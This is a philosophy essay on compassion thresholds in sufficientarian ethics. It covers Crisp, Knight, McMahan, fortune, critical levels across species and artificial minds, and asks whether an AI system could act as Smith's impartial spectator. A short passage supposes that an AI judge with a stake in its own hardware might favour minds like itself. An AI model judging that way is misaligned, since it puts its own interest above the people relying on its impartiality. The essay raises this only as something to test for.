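Weak sufficientarianism avoids these results because the extra weight it gives the worse off shrinks to zero as they approach the threshold. Suppose a unit of welfare counts for 1, plus 0.1 for each unit the recipient is below 25. Raising the person at 22 to 24 then counts for 1.3 plus 1.2, or 2.5. Raising one other person from 26 to 100 counts for 74, so helping the others would be better even if there were only one of them.

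Benbaji's dilemma loses its force against this view. With the threshold at 80, raising someone from 78 to 80 counts for 2.3, while the same gain for someone at 81 counts for 2. The person at 78 gets slightly more priority, which is about what one would expect for someone nearly as well off as the people in Beverly Hills.

The view also suits much of what Crisp says about compassion. His spectator is more concerned the worse off people are. If that concern shrinks as people approach the threshold, it should be slight just below it, and slight concern is a strange basis for absolute priority. Weak sufficientarians can accept that the spectator's compassion shrinks and then ends, and let benevolence outweigh it when the compassion is slight and the benefit to others is large.

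Weak sufficientarian views don't give people in agony the protection that Crisp's view does. With the weights above and a threshold of 25, raising ten people from 1 to 51 is worth 800, while giving chocolates to 15,000 people at 98 is worth 15,000. A weak sufficientarian who finds this intolerable could borrow the prioritarian's remedies, but then the threshold would do nothing to protect the ten.

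Crisp's view differs from these alternatives in having a sharp break at the threshold. Bossert and colleagues allow for the break by requiring only that the ranking change smoothly on each side of the threshold, not across it. Philosophers still disagree about whether such breaks are acceptable. In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, Cato and Chung examine recent attempts to defend sufficientarianism on this point.

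### Balancing enough against other aims

Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, accepts the sufficientarian claim that some threshold matters in itself. He objects only to giving people below it absolute priority, which he considers excessive in four ways. In his examples, the threshold is 100 and levels have no upper limit.

| What absolute priority neglects | Outcome Knight prefers | Outcome absolute priority requires |
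|---|---|---|
| The size of benefits | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 |
| The number of people who benefit | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | Saints at 200, sinners at 99 | Saints at 100, sinners at 200 |
| Distribution above the threshold | Two people at 200, one at 99 | One person at 300, two at 100 |

Crisp could say that the step from 99 to 100 is trivial and so has no priority. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial and a nontrivial benefit may be tiny. It is hard to believe that making a benefit very slightly larger could take it from counting for almost nothing to outranking everything above the threshold.

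The exemption for trivial benefits can also make the ranking of outcomes circular. Imagine one person at 22 and another at 100, with the threshold at 25. Twenty changes each give the first person a tenth of a unit and take three units from the second, so they end up at 24 and 40. If a tenth of a unit is trivial, nobody has priority in any of these changes. Each one lowers total welfare, so on the utilitarian view that Crisp favours in such cases, each makes things worse. But together the changes give the first person two units, which Crisp counts as nontrivial, so that person has priority and the changes make things better. The last outcome is then both worse and better than the first. Dropping the exemption removes the circularity, but then a tenth of a unit for someone below the threshold outranks any benefit to people above it.

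Knight imagines an airport that could replace its shabbiest terminal. A new one would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and more pleasant surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. Repairing the old terminal would injure nobody. He thinks building the new one would be justified, although this lets small conveniences outweigh injuries that could leave a few people below the threshold.

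The example is less clear than he suggests. Each worker faces only a small risk and has presumably agreed to take it for pay, whereas the person at 22 is certain to lose out and hasn't agreed to it. Knight answers that sufficientarians can't appeal to the workers' choice, because they ignore responsibility when someone is below the threshold. This answer works against many sufficientarians, but less clearly against Crisp, who allows that people may have weaker claims if they are responsible for being badly off.

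For the same reason, Knight's example of the saints and sinners is a weaker objection to Crisp than to others. The saints work tirelessly in useful jobs and deserve 200. The sinners started with the same abilities but lounge about or burn down their own houses, and deserve 90. A spectator who feels compassion only for people with a just claim might feel none for a sinner at 99, who already has more than he deserves.

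Knight's objection about distribution above the threshold also depends on his belief that priority to the worse off continues at every level, which Crisp denies. Knight would apply it even between someone at 999 and the only other person in the world, who is at 1,000. He objects to the outcome with one person at 300 and two at 100 because one person loses 100 units so that someone already just as well off can gain 100. That outcome has a total of 500, one more than the outcome he prefers, so a utilitarian would choose it too. Readers who side with Crisp about Beverly Hills will probably not share Knight's belief, though he thinks some may change their minds if the person at 999 is a unit lower only because of racial discrimination by someone now dead.

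Knight's best objections to Crisp are therefore about the size of benefits and the number of people who gain. They support what he calls weighted sufficientarianism, the view that getting people to the threshold is especially important but can be outweighed by other aims. In the version he finds most interesting, a distribution also improves as total welfare rises, as the worse off do better, and as it more closely reflects what people are responsible for.

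Someone still has to choose the weights. Knight tries counting each unit of welfare below the threshold as 101 and each unit above it as 1. If the threshold is 100, one person at 200 and another at 99 give a total of 20,199, while two people at 100 give 20,200. This weighting therefore favors the same outcome as absolute priority, and a unit below the threshold would have to count for less than 100 to reverse the result. But even a weight of 101 is far from absolute. In Crisp's case, raising one person from 22 to 24 would count for 202, which is more than the 148 for raising two others from 26 to 100 but less than the 222 for raising three.

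A spectator could accept a weighting like this and still be compassionate. She would feel special concern for the person at 22 and ordinary benevolence towards everyone, but would sometimes decide that the others stood to gain too much to ignore. Unlike weak sufficientarianism, this view can keep a sudden change in people's claims at the threshold. But compassion would no longer settle what to do, because we can know that the spectator feels it for someone at 22 without knowing whether a unit for that person should count ten or ninety times as much as a unit for someone at 26.

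## Whether the threshold rises when others are far better off

A threshold set at a number like 25 or 80 stays the same however well other beings are doing. Crisp wondered whether it should. He imagined an impartial spectator who knows that the universe contains trillions of beings, all with much better lives than anyone on Earth. Would this spectator still think the people in Beverly Hills have enough, or would compassion now extend to people at much higher levels of well-being?

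He admits that "it is hard to know how to answer such questions", but his intuition, on reflection, is that about eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough. Cholewa finds the passage very ambiguous but thinks it probably means that the threshold is fixed and applies to every comparison, even between separate worlds, and the words "any being" support that reading.

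News of the trillions could raise the threshold in two ways. It could show that lives can go much better than we had supposed, so that we were wrong about how much is enough. Crisp seems to have this in mind when he asks whether he relied on too narrow a conception of welfare. Or the mere fact that others are better off could make our own lives fall short. To separate the two, suppose the spectator learns that such lives are possible but that nobody has ever lived one. The spectator still learns just as much about how good a life can be. If that is enough to raise the threshold, then the threshold is fixed and was always higher than we thought. It depends on how others fare only if the trillions must actually exist for it to rise.

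Some support for a fixed threshold comes from cases where other people's good fortune seems to take nothing from us. In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, McMahan imagines living in a small colony on a distant planet, with hardly any contact with Earth, and hearing that everyone on Earth has become far more intelligent. He doubts that the colonists would think they had suddenly become unfortunate. He also says that we do not regard ourselves as unfortunate for not being gods.

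These cases don't support eighty years in particular, because people can lack a great deal without knowing it. McMahan points out that in some periods human life in general was nasty, brutish and short, and we want to say that virtually everyone was unfortunate then. Someone living at that time might have been sure that forty good years were enough for any being. We would disagree, and a spectator who knew the trillions might disagree with us about eighty. We are not the best judges of whether eighty is enough, because most of our friends die at around that age.

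"Any being" also covers beings very unlike us. One that takes three hundred years to grow up would still be a small child if it died at eighty. Crisp means an amount of welfare, not a number of years, so he would have to say that this child had enough if its eighty years went as well as a good human life. Anyone who finds that hard to accept may want a higher threshold for a being that is capable of more, or that belongs to a group whose members usually have more. The threshold could also depend on how well others are actually doing, and rise as they get further ahead.

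### The contented dog

Crisp's case of the contented dog shows the most awkward result of a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 5, raising the dog from 3 to 4 with better biscuits takes priority over raising a thousand humans in pain from 6 to 20. The dog would still come first if there were a million humans, or if the relief raised them all to 100.

A higher threshold helps these humans. If it is 25, they are below it too, and we have to weigh the benefits. On the weights in Crisp's table, the biscuits are worth 98 and the pain relief is worth 1,239 for each human, so the humans come first. But the dog now comes before humans at 26, whose lives may still be hard. Wherever the threshold is, the dog will come before people just above it. If no dog can reach 25, the dog will also keep its priority as long as we can do something nontrivial for it, and there are a great many animals.

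Crisp thinks the main theories of welfare imply that a contented dog's welfare is not much higher than 3. If welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, many humans have more of it than any animal, partly because they live longer and can enjoy more kinds of thing. If it is getting what one wants, humans have more desires and more complex ones. If it is having certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, most humans again do better. The point about desires is weak as it stands, since a person with many complex desires may also have many unsatisfied ones, though few people would change places with the dog.

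Crisp is therefore willing to let the dog have its biscuits. He draws a parallel with benevolence, which most people feel more strongly towards humans than towards other animals. He illustrates this by comparing common attitudes to slavery and factory farming. But a spectator's benevolence should ignore species, and perhaps compassion should too. Crisp says he can even bring himself to feel compassion, or perhaps pity, for contented animals. McMahan repeats a story about an earlier philosopher, J. M. E. McTaggart, who would not turn his cat out of his favourite armchair because he pitied it for being a cat and not a person.

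This pity is easier to understand if we imagine a human living at the same level. McMahan supposes that a stroke leaves Bertrand Russell with about the welfare of a contented dog. Everyone would think this terrible for Russell. If such a life is so poor for Russell, a spectator who imagines being in the dog's position may find it just as poor for the dog, although the dog has never known anything else.

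But Russell, unlike the dog, has lost something. Benbaji relies on a similar distinction, since he thinks that losing personhood makes a life not worth living but doesn't conclude this about animals, who were never persons. Also, if the spectator is supposed to pity the dog for its limited mind, better biscuits would leave it as badly off in that respect as before. The pity would be a better reason to make the dog cleverer, if that were possible.

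Crisp ties compassion to lacking something, and he concedes that it is unclear how a highly contented dog's life could have gone better. He could say either that the dog lacks welfare, even though it has everything a dog could have, or that it lacks nothing at all.

### Measuring a life against its possibilities

McMahan takes the second course. He distinguishes a being's welfare level from what he calls its fortune, or how well its life is going by some appropriate standard. The dog has a low welfare level but may be flourishing, while a human at the same level would be very badly off. If compassion depended on fortune, the spectator would feel it for the humans in pain and not for the dog, and the biscuits would lose their priority.

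It is hard to say what standard a being's welfare should be compared with. Most people seem to use what is normal for its species, but McMahan thinks this can give the wrong answer. He imagines a chimpanzee to which scientists give the mental capacities of a ten-year-old child. Some years later it suffers brain damage, and then lives contentedly among ordinary chimpanzees. It is doing well for a chimpanzee, yet its condition seems unfortunate, just as a child's would after a similar loss. McMahan therefore compares a being's welfare with the levels it could reach with the highest capacities it has ever had, or was born with the potential to develop.

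By this standard, people born with severe cognitive disabilities need not be unfortunate, any more than the dog is, because they may never have had the potential for higher capacities. He recognises that many readers will find this painful. He also does not know exactly where a being's own potential ends. If doctors could add new tissue to a brain, we might say that everyone who could benefit had the potential all along. But the same might then be true of animals, in which case the dog would be unfortunate after all.

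Fortune has a stranger result for beings with much greater capacities than ours. Imagine that one of the trillions could reach 1,000 but is only at 300, because its work is dull and it has few friends, while a human who could reach 101 is at 90. If compassion follows fortune, the spectator feels it for the being at 300, which is far below its potential, and not for the human, who is flourishing. With absolute priority added, any nontrivial benefit to that being would come before any benefit to humans at 90, because they are capable of less, even though its life is already much better than theirs.

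### A human in the dog's place

A fixed threshold has no such result, but Crisp's pity for the dog makes it harder for him to say where one should be. He suggested that the spectator might feel compassion for a dog just because its mental capacities are relatively meagre, and ours are also meagre compared with those of the trillions. To a being at 1,000, a human at 90 may look much as the dog looks to us, contented and well cared for but ignorant of most of what makes life good.

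If "meagre" means small compared with someone else's, the spectator should start to pity us as soon as the trillions exist. If it means small by a standard that doesn't depend on who else exists, we need to know why a good human life meets that standard and a good dog's life does not. One of the trillions might be just as sure that no being could have enough with less than eight thousand years. The spectator is supposed to be impartial, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the right level were one that Crisp's own species can comfortably reach.

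He could answer that eighty good years are long enough for everything that matters most. He would then have to explain what a human life requires beyond comfort, and the explanation would have to apply to minds that can do much more with their time.

Crisp set the Beverly Hills case in a world of its own, and we can do the same here by imagining a world that contains only humans at 90, in which the spectator finds nothing to pity. We then add the trillions, far away and unknown to the humans, whose lives stay exactly as they were. If the spectator begins to pity the humans, the new feeling is about the gap, because the only change is that the trillions exist and have more.

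The method gives less support to Crisp's view of the dog. Many people would find nothing to pity in a world that contained only contented dogs, which suggests that any pity they feel for dogs in our world comes from comparing them with us. With a fixed threshold above 3, Crisp has to say that the spectator would pity the dogs even if no human had ever lived. Readers who can't believe this have a reason to prefer fortune, despite its results higher up the scale.

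The case is different if the trillions live among us, because their advantages can make our own lives worse. McMahan imagines waking up to find that everyone else has become far more intelligent overnight. He thinks you would be unfortunate, partly because others would probably leave you behind and outcompete you. But if this lowered your welfare from 90 to 20, you would already have a special claim under a threshold of 25, without raising it. The other reason is that you would compare yourself with the people around you and feel aggrieved that you alone had missed a great benefit. This reason could apply even if your life went as well as before.

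Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, gives this kind of comparison more weight. McMahan had argued that if the enhanced chimpanzees became the majority, it would be absurd to say that ordinary ones had become unfortunate. Grau instead imagines that humans have become much more intelligent and one is born with what is now normal intelligence. He sees nothing absurd in saying that this person suffers a tragic deprivation.

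But Grau allows that pitying this person would come to seem absurd if we thought of the cleverer humans as a different kind and of her as a "classic" human. The trillions presumably are a different kind, so his argument gives us little reason to pity humanity because of them. His argument also makes how we judge a person's life depend partly on how we classify her neighbours. That may be how we ordinarily use a word like "deprived", but it is a poor basis for deciding whose claims come first, because her life goes no better or worse whichever class we put her in.

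### Thresholds that move with others

Some poverty lines are set at a fraction of the median income. A compassion threshold could work in the same way and always be half the median welfare level. If the trillions are all at 1,000 and they count, it is 500, and the people with fine wine in Beverly Hills are far below it. The three ways of placing the threshold then disagree about who has enough:

| Being | Fixed threshold of 25 | Fortune | Half the median |
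|---|---|---|---|
| Contented dog at 3 | Falls short | Has enough | Falls short |
| Human in pain at 6 | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |
| Flourishing human at 90 | Has enough | Has enough | Falls short |
| Being at 300 that could reach 1,000 | Has enough | Falls short | Falls short |

McMahan mentions the public's pity for Michael Jackson during his troubles, which apparently assumed that a star entertainer is deprived if he has anything less than perfect bliss. If the threshold were half the median, the spectator would have to take a similar view of everyone at 90. If people below the threshold also had absolute priority, giving those at 90 another case of wine would come before any benefit to the trillions.

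A moving threshold can also make levelling down an improvement. Suppose all humans are at 90 and a disaster brings the trillions down from 1,000 to 180. The median is now 180 and the threshold is 90, so nobody falls short any more. If we rank outcomes first by how far people fall short, as absolute priority requires, the disaster has made things better overall. This is worse than the result that troubles egalitarians, who can at least say that levelling down is bad on balance.

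Crisp therefore has an argument for a fixed threshold that does not depend on his intuition about eighty years. The disaster benefits nobody, so his rule against levelling down excludes any threshold that would make the disaster count as an improvement. The argument does not establish where a fixed threshold should be.

Egalitarians may still want the position of others to matter. Temkin thought it did in his three versions of the Andrea and Becky case, though he attributed this to fairness, not compassion. Cholewa tries to combine the two ideas with two thresholds. One is fixed, at 25 in his example, and people below it have absolute priority. In a society whose groups range from 30 to 50, everyone has enough by that standard. The other threshold rises as people become better off. It might start at 40, and people below it have some priority, which other considerations can outweigh. Once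 every group has passed 40, it moves to 45, and so on, so that the society keeps moving towards equality.

Under this proposal, nobody at 90 gets absolute priority just because the trillions are better off. The moving threshold also applies only among people or groups whom we can reasonably compare. Humans at 90 have enough in every sense if the trillions live in a separate universe, but have some priority over them if both belong to the same society. Cholewa leaves the limits of comparison to further research, but suggests that in politics they might be the borders of a state or of a body such as the European Union.

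Those limits are important but hard to defend. McMahan thinks people usually compare themselves with whatever group they happen to identify with. A poor American may feel unfortunate compared with other Americans while being better off than most of the world. Because such groups are arbitrary, he denies that falling behind one's own group creates a claim of justice. Cholewa can reply that living in the same society is less arbitrary than a feeling of belonging, but borders are often a matter of luck too.

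The moving threshold also does little of what a threshold is supposed to do. When it rises from 40 to 45, a person at 42 stops having enough in the second sense, although her life is no worse than before. The gap between her and others seems to be what matters here, and we could account for it directly by giving people more priority the further behind they are. Cholewa would probably not mind this description, since he presents his view as combining sufficientarianism with a kind of egalitarianism.

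### Different levels for different species

*Multi-species population ethics with critical levels* (Cato and Ishida 2022) formally examines thresholds that differ by species. In population ethics, a critical level determines whether adding a life makes an outcome better or worse, whereas a compassion threshold determines who has priority among beings who exist anyway. A view could therefore set different critical levels for humans and dogs but use one compassion threshold for both. But the reasons for and against varying each by species are similar.

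In the simplest version, each human or animal contributes their welfare level minus the critical level for their species, and the outcome with the higher total is better. Earlier writers had set a higher critical level for humans than for animals, because humans can care about their past and future in a way that mice and fish can't. If the human critical level is 10 and the animal one is 0, a thousand humans at 90 contribute 80,000 in total, while 80,001 animals at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, contribute 80,001. For any number of happy humans, some number of such animals would be better.

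If the animal level is higher than the human one, the opposite problem arises. With a human level of 10 and an animal level of 20, an animal at 15 has a life worth living but contributes −5. A human at −5, whose life is worse than nothing, contributes −15. A world with only that miserable human is then better than a world with four or more of the animals. Cato and Ishida prove that if the two levels differ and neither is negative, a view of this sort must accept at least one of these conclusions, and they would accept the second.

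Cato and Ishida do so partly because they doubt that greater capacities call for a higher level. They imagine the Eloi, humans with much lower cognitive capacities than ours. If the critical level is 10 for the Eloi and 20 for us, adding a person at 15 is good if that person is one of the Eloi and bad if they are one of us, even though the two lives are equally good for the people living them. They find this implausible. A compassion threshold that varied with capacity would give one of us at 15 a special claim but give one of the Eloi at 15 none. People who measure fortune already accept something like this about humans and dogs, but it is harder to accept about two groups of humans.

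Impartiality also favours a single level. Suppose an outcome stays equally good when any two beings, of whatever species, swap welfare levels. Cato and Ishida note that critical levels, if they exist, must then be the same for every species, provided that adding the same beings to two outcomes never changes which is better. This condition would also stop the trillions from raising a compassion threshold, since they would be added to both outcomes.

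Crisp's spectator, who ignores species, could accept the exchange. Someone who believes in fortune would not, because she thinks it is much worse for a human to be at 3 and a dog at 90 than the reverse. The theorem can't prove her wrong, but it implies that she must reject a very simple form of impartiality.

### Artificial minds below the threshold

Crisp discusses humans and animals, but his principle applies to any being that has a welfare level. If artificial minds can fare badly, those below the threshold would take priority over humans above it. With a threshold of 25, a nontrivial benefit to an artificial mind at 10 would outrank any benefit to humans at 60, however many humans there were. Humans at 60 would have no priority over artificial minds at 1,000, because both would have enough.

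Artificial minds could make the problem of the dog much larger, since a company might run millions of copies of a simple mind that is content at 3. With a fixed threshold, all of them would have absolute priority over humans above it. If compassion depended on fortune, these minds might have no special claim, because they would be doing about as well as they could, but a highly gifted mind stuck at 300 would have one. The company could avoid the conflict by not making minds that would live below the threshold. Crisp's principle doesn't cover that decision, because it only ranks benefits to beings who will exist in any case.

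## Whether an AI could be the impartial spectator

Suppose a power shortage forces a choice between heating the homes of humans at welfare level 60 and running the computers that sustain artificial minds at level 10. The artificial minds would want the compassion threshold set between those two levels, which would give them absolute priority, and the humans would want it set anywhere else. Neither side could trust the other to say where the impartial spectator's compassion ends. An AI system with nothing to gain either way might seem a better judge, but whether it could replace the spectator depends on the role the spectator is meant to play.

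### Standard, adviser and ruler

The spectator could be a standard, an adviser or a ruler. If it is a standard, people have enough at a certain level because the spectator's compassion ends there. An adviser only estimates where an ideal spectator's compassion would end, and can be mistaken. A ruler's judgement takes effect even when it is mistaken, because others have to act on it.

On Crisp's account, no actual being could be the standard. His spectator is imaginary, and its compassion follows just claims. If an AI system stopped feeling compassion for people once they reached a welfare level of 25, and a software update lowered that threshold to 20, someone at 22 would not lose their claim to help because of the update. The same goes for a wise human judge who becomes less compassionate with age. We would accept either of them as the spectator only while their compassion matched people's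 just claims, so we would be judging them by those claims.

Nir Ben-Moshe gives the spectator's responses more authority in his book *Idealization and the Moral Point of View*. In an interview, Cheng's *Nir Ben-Moshe’s new book draws on Adam Smith to explore morality* (2026), he compares moral judgements with judgements of colour. To find out whether something is red, we ask how it looks to people with good eyes in normal daylight, and treat their answer as authoritative. He thinks the correctness of a moral judgement similarly depends on how a well-informed, impartial spectator would respond. But he warns that it would be circular to define the right conditions as the ones in which people get the right results.

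On this view, an actual being might come close to being the standard, as ordinary people in daylight do for colour, so an AI system that was informed and impartial enough could qualify. But Ben-Moshe also says the spectator must be accessible to most people, and he traces its authority to their desire to be worthy of approval. If nobody could follow how a system reached its verdicts, people would have little reason to want its approval. A spectator could also be informed and impartial without being compassionate, and Crisp needs a compassionate spectator.

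### A god or a neighbour

AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (*The Theory of Moral Sentiments*) describes Smith's spectators as ranging from the humble to the divine. A neighbour who sees you bickering with your spouse on an evening walk is impartial because the quarrel has nothing to do with him. But he has his biases, and he would be little use as a judge of events in a distant country. At the other extreme is a God-like figure with superhuman knowledge and benevolence towards all humankind.

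Scholars disagree about whether Smith's impartial spectator is ever divine. Klein, Swanson and Young (2025), in *The Impartial Spectator Rises*, accept that he used the phrase in several senses, but argue that its highest sense refers to God or a God-like being, whom they call Joy. They accuse other scholars of oversimplifying the idea by ignoring a crucial paragraph. Weinstein (2026), in *Adam Smith’s Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer*, replied that we should read Smith's religious language as metaphor and that the spectator has the limits of the human imagination. Klein and Young (2026), in *Adam Smith’s Beholderism Redux*, answered with a further account of the disputed paragraph.

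The God-like reading makes an AI spectator easier to imagine, because a machine can take in far more facts than any neighbour, though it would still need to be benevolent. Superhuman knowledge is irrelevant on the human reading. Weinstein argued in *My Understanding of Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator* (2016) that the spectator knows no more than the person who imagines it.

Crisp need not use the spectator as Smith did, but Weinstein's point applies to him too. When Crisp asks how a spectator would feel about us after learning of trillions of beings with far better lives, the spectator can only feel what Crisp can imagine it feeling. An AI system might describe those lives in more detail than he could, but it would have learned to describe them from human writing, so it might share some of his blind spots.

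Samuel Fleischacker also thinks the spectator is an "eminently human figure", but in *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator* he concedes that this makes it harder for Smith to deal with cultural relativism. A spectator who shares a society's outlook may put the threshold wherever that society puts it. Ben-Moshe tries to avoid this by distinguishing a societal spectator, who applies a society's standards fairly and with full knowledge, from a universal spectator, who judges the standards themselves and takes everyone's interests into account. He told Cheng that in 1930s Germany a societal spectator might have accepted many standards of the time, including discriminatory ones that a universal spectator would have ruled out. Crisp needs the universal kind, because his spectator has to consider all beings.

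### Proposals for an artificial adviser

The philosopher Roderick Firth required even more of his ideal observer. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) lists his six requirements. The observer knows all non-ethical facts and can picture them all at once. It has no interests at stake and no emotions that affect its judgement, it is consistent, and it is otherwise a normal person. Firth required it to know every non-ethical fact, not just the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are relevant would already assume something about what is right.

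No human meets these requirements, and Giubilini and Savulescu think software could come closer. Their artificial moral advisor would gather facts, apply its user's moral principles to them and recommend what to do. If you cared about animals, for instance, it could find you a restaurant that doesn't buy meat from intensive farms. Moral experts would set some limits so it wouldn't advise anyone to kill or steal.

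This adviser couldn't settle where the compassion threshold is, because its advice always depends on what the user already believes. If Crisp and a prioritarian both asked it about the Beverly Hills case, it would give each of them the answer they already held. It could still help people change their minds, because Giubilini and Savulescu expect some of its advice to seem wrong to its users, who would then have to reconsider either their principles or their reactions. Someone who asked it to give absolute priority to everyone below 80 would see how many schools and parks a city would have to give up, and might reconsider.

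The AI that Giubilini and Savulescu propose is also a strange candidate for Crisp's spectator, whose compassion determines who has enough. They want it to be free of emotion, including compassion, as they take Firth's observer to be, so it would resemble Crisp's spectator less as it came closer to meeting Firth's description.

Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, starts instead from Smith, whose critics complain that his spectator has the biases of its society, that there is no clear procedure for consulting it, and that we can't tell in advance whether its suggestions are justified. Tomczak hopes that AI could help with the bias, since a system can learn from a much wider range of circumstances than one person could meet. We also know how to ask it a question. But he warns that a system with no knowledge beyond our own society could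 amplify our mistakes, because we and the system would learn from each other.

Tomczak finds the question of justification much harder. Suppose you imagine a spectator whose compassion ends at 40, and an AI system tells you that it ends at 55. You could ask the system for its reasons and understand them, and still have no way to tell which answer was right. He therefore recommends using the system to supplement your judgement where you know it is weak, and leaves the responsibility with you.

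In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) thinks large language models may be impartial in a way that people can't be. John Rawls asked us to imagine choosing principles of justice without knowing who we would turn out to be. People can't forget who they are, and a rich person who tries still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. A language model has no childhood or inherited wealth, and it loses nothing when taxes rise. It has also learned from text describing a great many lives, so Neuman suggests it might offer a "view from everywhere".

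Neuman cautions that a fair-sounding answer from a model may come from impartial reasoning, but it may also be an average of the opinions in its training text, or reflect the educated institutions that produced so much of that text. Developers may also have rewarded the model for talking about fairness and inclusion. To tell these apart, he proposes asking about invented peoples, such as the Orins and the Belans, and specifying each group's income and health. If the model's judgment changes when real groups replace the invented ones in the same circumstances, it is responding to the names.

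Researchers could adapt this to look for a compassion threshold. They could describe the lives of some Orins and some slightly better-off Belans in detail, without numbers, and ask the model which group should get a benefit that would do equal good to either. They could then improve both sets of lives until the model stopped favoring the Orins. If that happened at about the same point however they worded the question, the model would have a stable threshold. That threshold might still be wrong because, as Neuman remarks, no amount of text can turn an "is" into an "ought".

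### Whether the compassion has to be felt

An AI system might say all the right things about suffering without feeling anything. Douglas Den Uyl, in AdamSmithWorks' *Artificial Sociality* (2025), explains why this might have mattered to Smith. Smith thought that when someone grieves, a spectator tries to imagine her whole situation, and she calms her grief to a level the spectator can share. Their feelings never become identical, but they can be in harmony. Den Uyl stresses that this takes effort from both. A robot that displays grief at the right moment has only matched her feeling. He leaves open whether robots could ever enter into another's circumstances, but his brief experience with the companion chatbot Replika makes him doubt that present ones do.

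Den Uyl, however, is writing about companionship, and Crisp's spectator is not a companion to the people it judges. It considers thousands of lives at once, and those people don't have to adjust their feelings to suit it. But it must understand how good or bad each life is for the person living it, and a judge who has never been in pain may underrate pain.

People face this difficulty too. A young doctor hasn't had most of her patients' diseases, and she learns how bad they are partly from what patients tell her. A language model has much more of this testimony, though Neuman is right that the model may contain descriptions of suffering without any understanding of what suffering is like. We could partly test whether the descriptions are enough by seeing how well a model predicts what people who have lived both with and without a certain illness say about the difference.

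Ben-Moshe's comparison with colour shows how a judgement can be accurate without the experience. A shop can use an instrument to measure the light a cloth reflects and tell customers that the cloth is red, though the instrument sees nothing. In the same way, a system that felt nothing might report correctly where a spectator's compassion would end. Giubilini and Savulescu go further and argue that we need a dispassionate view to know which emotions are appropriate. They think emotions mainly draw our attention to what matters and stand in for calculations we have no time to make, and that software could do both jobs better. They admit that software couldn't do everything. For example, if believing that something is wrong consists partly of disapproving of it, people would have to supply the disapproval.

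The instrument works only because somebody once checked its readings against what people saw, and we have no way to check an AI system against the impartial spectator. We could compare it with the compassion of real people, but their compassion fades for bad reasons as well as good ones. We could also use an independent account of who has a just claim, but then we would no longer need the spectator. This is a more serious obstacle than the lack of feeling, because even if an AI felt compassion as deeply as any human, we would still have to ask whether its compassion ended in the right place.

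If compassion is a feeling, as Crisp believes, a system without feelings couldn't be his impartial spectator, because it would lack compassion, the virtue that defines the spectator. It could still be a good adviser about compassion.

### Judges with a stake

The judge in the power shortage is supposed to have nothing to gain. Neuman notes that a conventional chatbot has no property, family or position to lose, but that this may change as AI systems acquire lasting memories, long-term goals and roles in organisations. A system whose own hardware depended on the outcome would have a stake in it. Neuman concludes that in a fair version of Rawls's thought experiment, the chooser must not know whether they will be a human or an artificial being.

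We could test a system's impartiality by asking it to choose between humans at a welfare level of 60 and artificial minds at 10, then swapping the levels while keeping the benefits the same. An impartial judge should decide by the welfare levels, regardless of which group is at which. A system could fail by favouring minds like its own, or by favouring humans every time if its developers had trained it to. It isn't obvious which minds are like its own, since a language model might have more in common with the people whose writing it learned from than with a simple artificial mind that is content at 3.

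Human judges would also have trouble with this test. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which most adults said they would save a human stranger before a chimpanzee, even when the human was equally or less intelligent. In a conflict between humans and AI beings, every human judge also belongs to one of the sides. A verdict from either kind of judge would be most convincing if it went against the judge's own side, such as a human panel's decision to give the power to the artificial minds. An AI system's decision in favour of humans would be less convincing if humans had trained it to decide that way.

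To test how language models treat animals, Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 models 1,003 statements, such as one in which somebody admires a new pigskin jacket for its softness. On average, the models classed 86 per cent of the statements as speciesist, or discriminating by species, but only 34 per cent as morally wrong. An impartial spectator might also find some speciesist statements morally acceptable, so the gap alone does not show that the models are biased.

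The pattern of the answers is harder to defend. The models condemned 49 per cent of the statements about fur but only 28 per cent of those about meat, and 69 per cent of those about rabbits but only 27 per cent of those about sheep. The statements may have described different uses of rabbits and sheep, which would explain some of the difference. But the answers closely follow Western custom, which is a poor guide to a sheep's welfare. The models resembled Ben-Moshe's societal spectator more than his universal one. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Within this group, though, the more capable models did not consistently condemn more of the statements.

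In another experiment, seven models had to choose which of two sinking boats to rescue. In some versions, one boat held a single human and the other held one to a hundred dogs or pigs. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people had in earlier research, although they expressed slightly less speciesist attitudes on a questionnaire. They showed no preference for the human when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, and tended to save the animal when its capacities were greater. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models were weighing mental capacity rather than species.

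If so, humans would have reason to fear such a judge even if it had no loyalty to other AI systems, because it would favour artificial minds over humans simply for being cleverer. Crisp's spectator would tend to do the opposite, and might even put a contented dog before humans in pain. But the boats are not a good test of this, because a human who drowns probably loses more than a pig does, so a judge who cared only about the size of the loss might make the same choices. To find out whether a model's concern ends at some welfare level, researchers would have to keep the benefit the same and change only how well off the recipients are. They could also include artificial minds among the recipients.

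### Dividing a treasure

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on what counts as an acceptable share. They used answers from 150 people, who had each considered ten cases, and gave the models the same cases. In a typical case, you are one of four pirates who have found ten objects worth $236 to you in total. You get a trophy and a jacket, which you value at $73, and the other pirates get the rest. An equal share would be worth $59 to you, so you have more than that. The question is whether your share is acceptable.

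Some of the shares met only a looser standard. For example, a pirate might have less than a quarter but be one object short of it. People found such shares acceptable about half the time. Most of the models accepted them much less often, and those with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

Han and colleagues also asked some participants whether they would keep their share or swap it for another pirate's. Keeping it counted as judging it fair. The results for people and three of the models were:

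| Judge | Found the share acceptable | Kept the share when offered a swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

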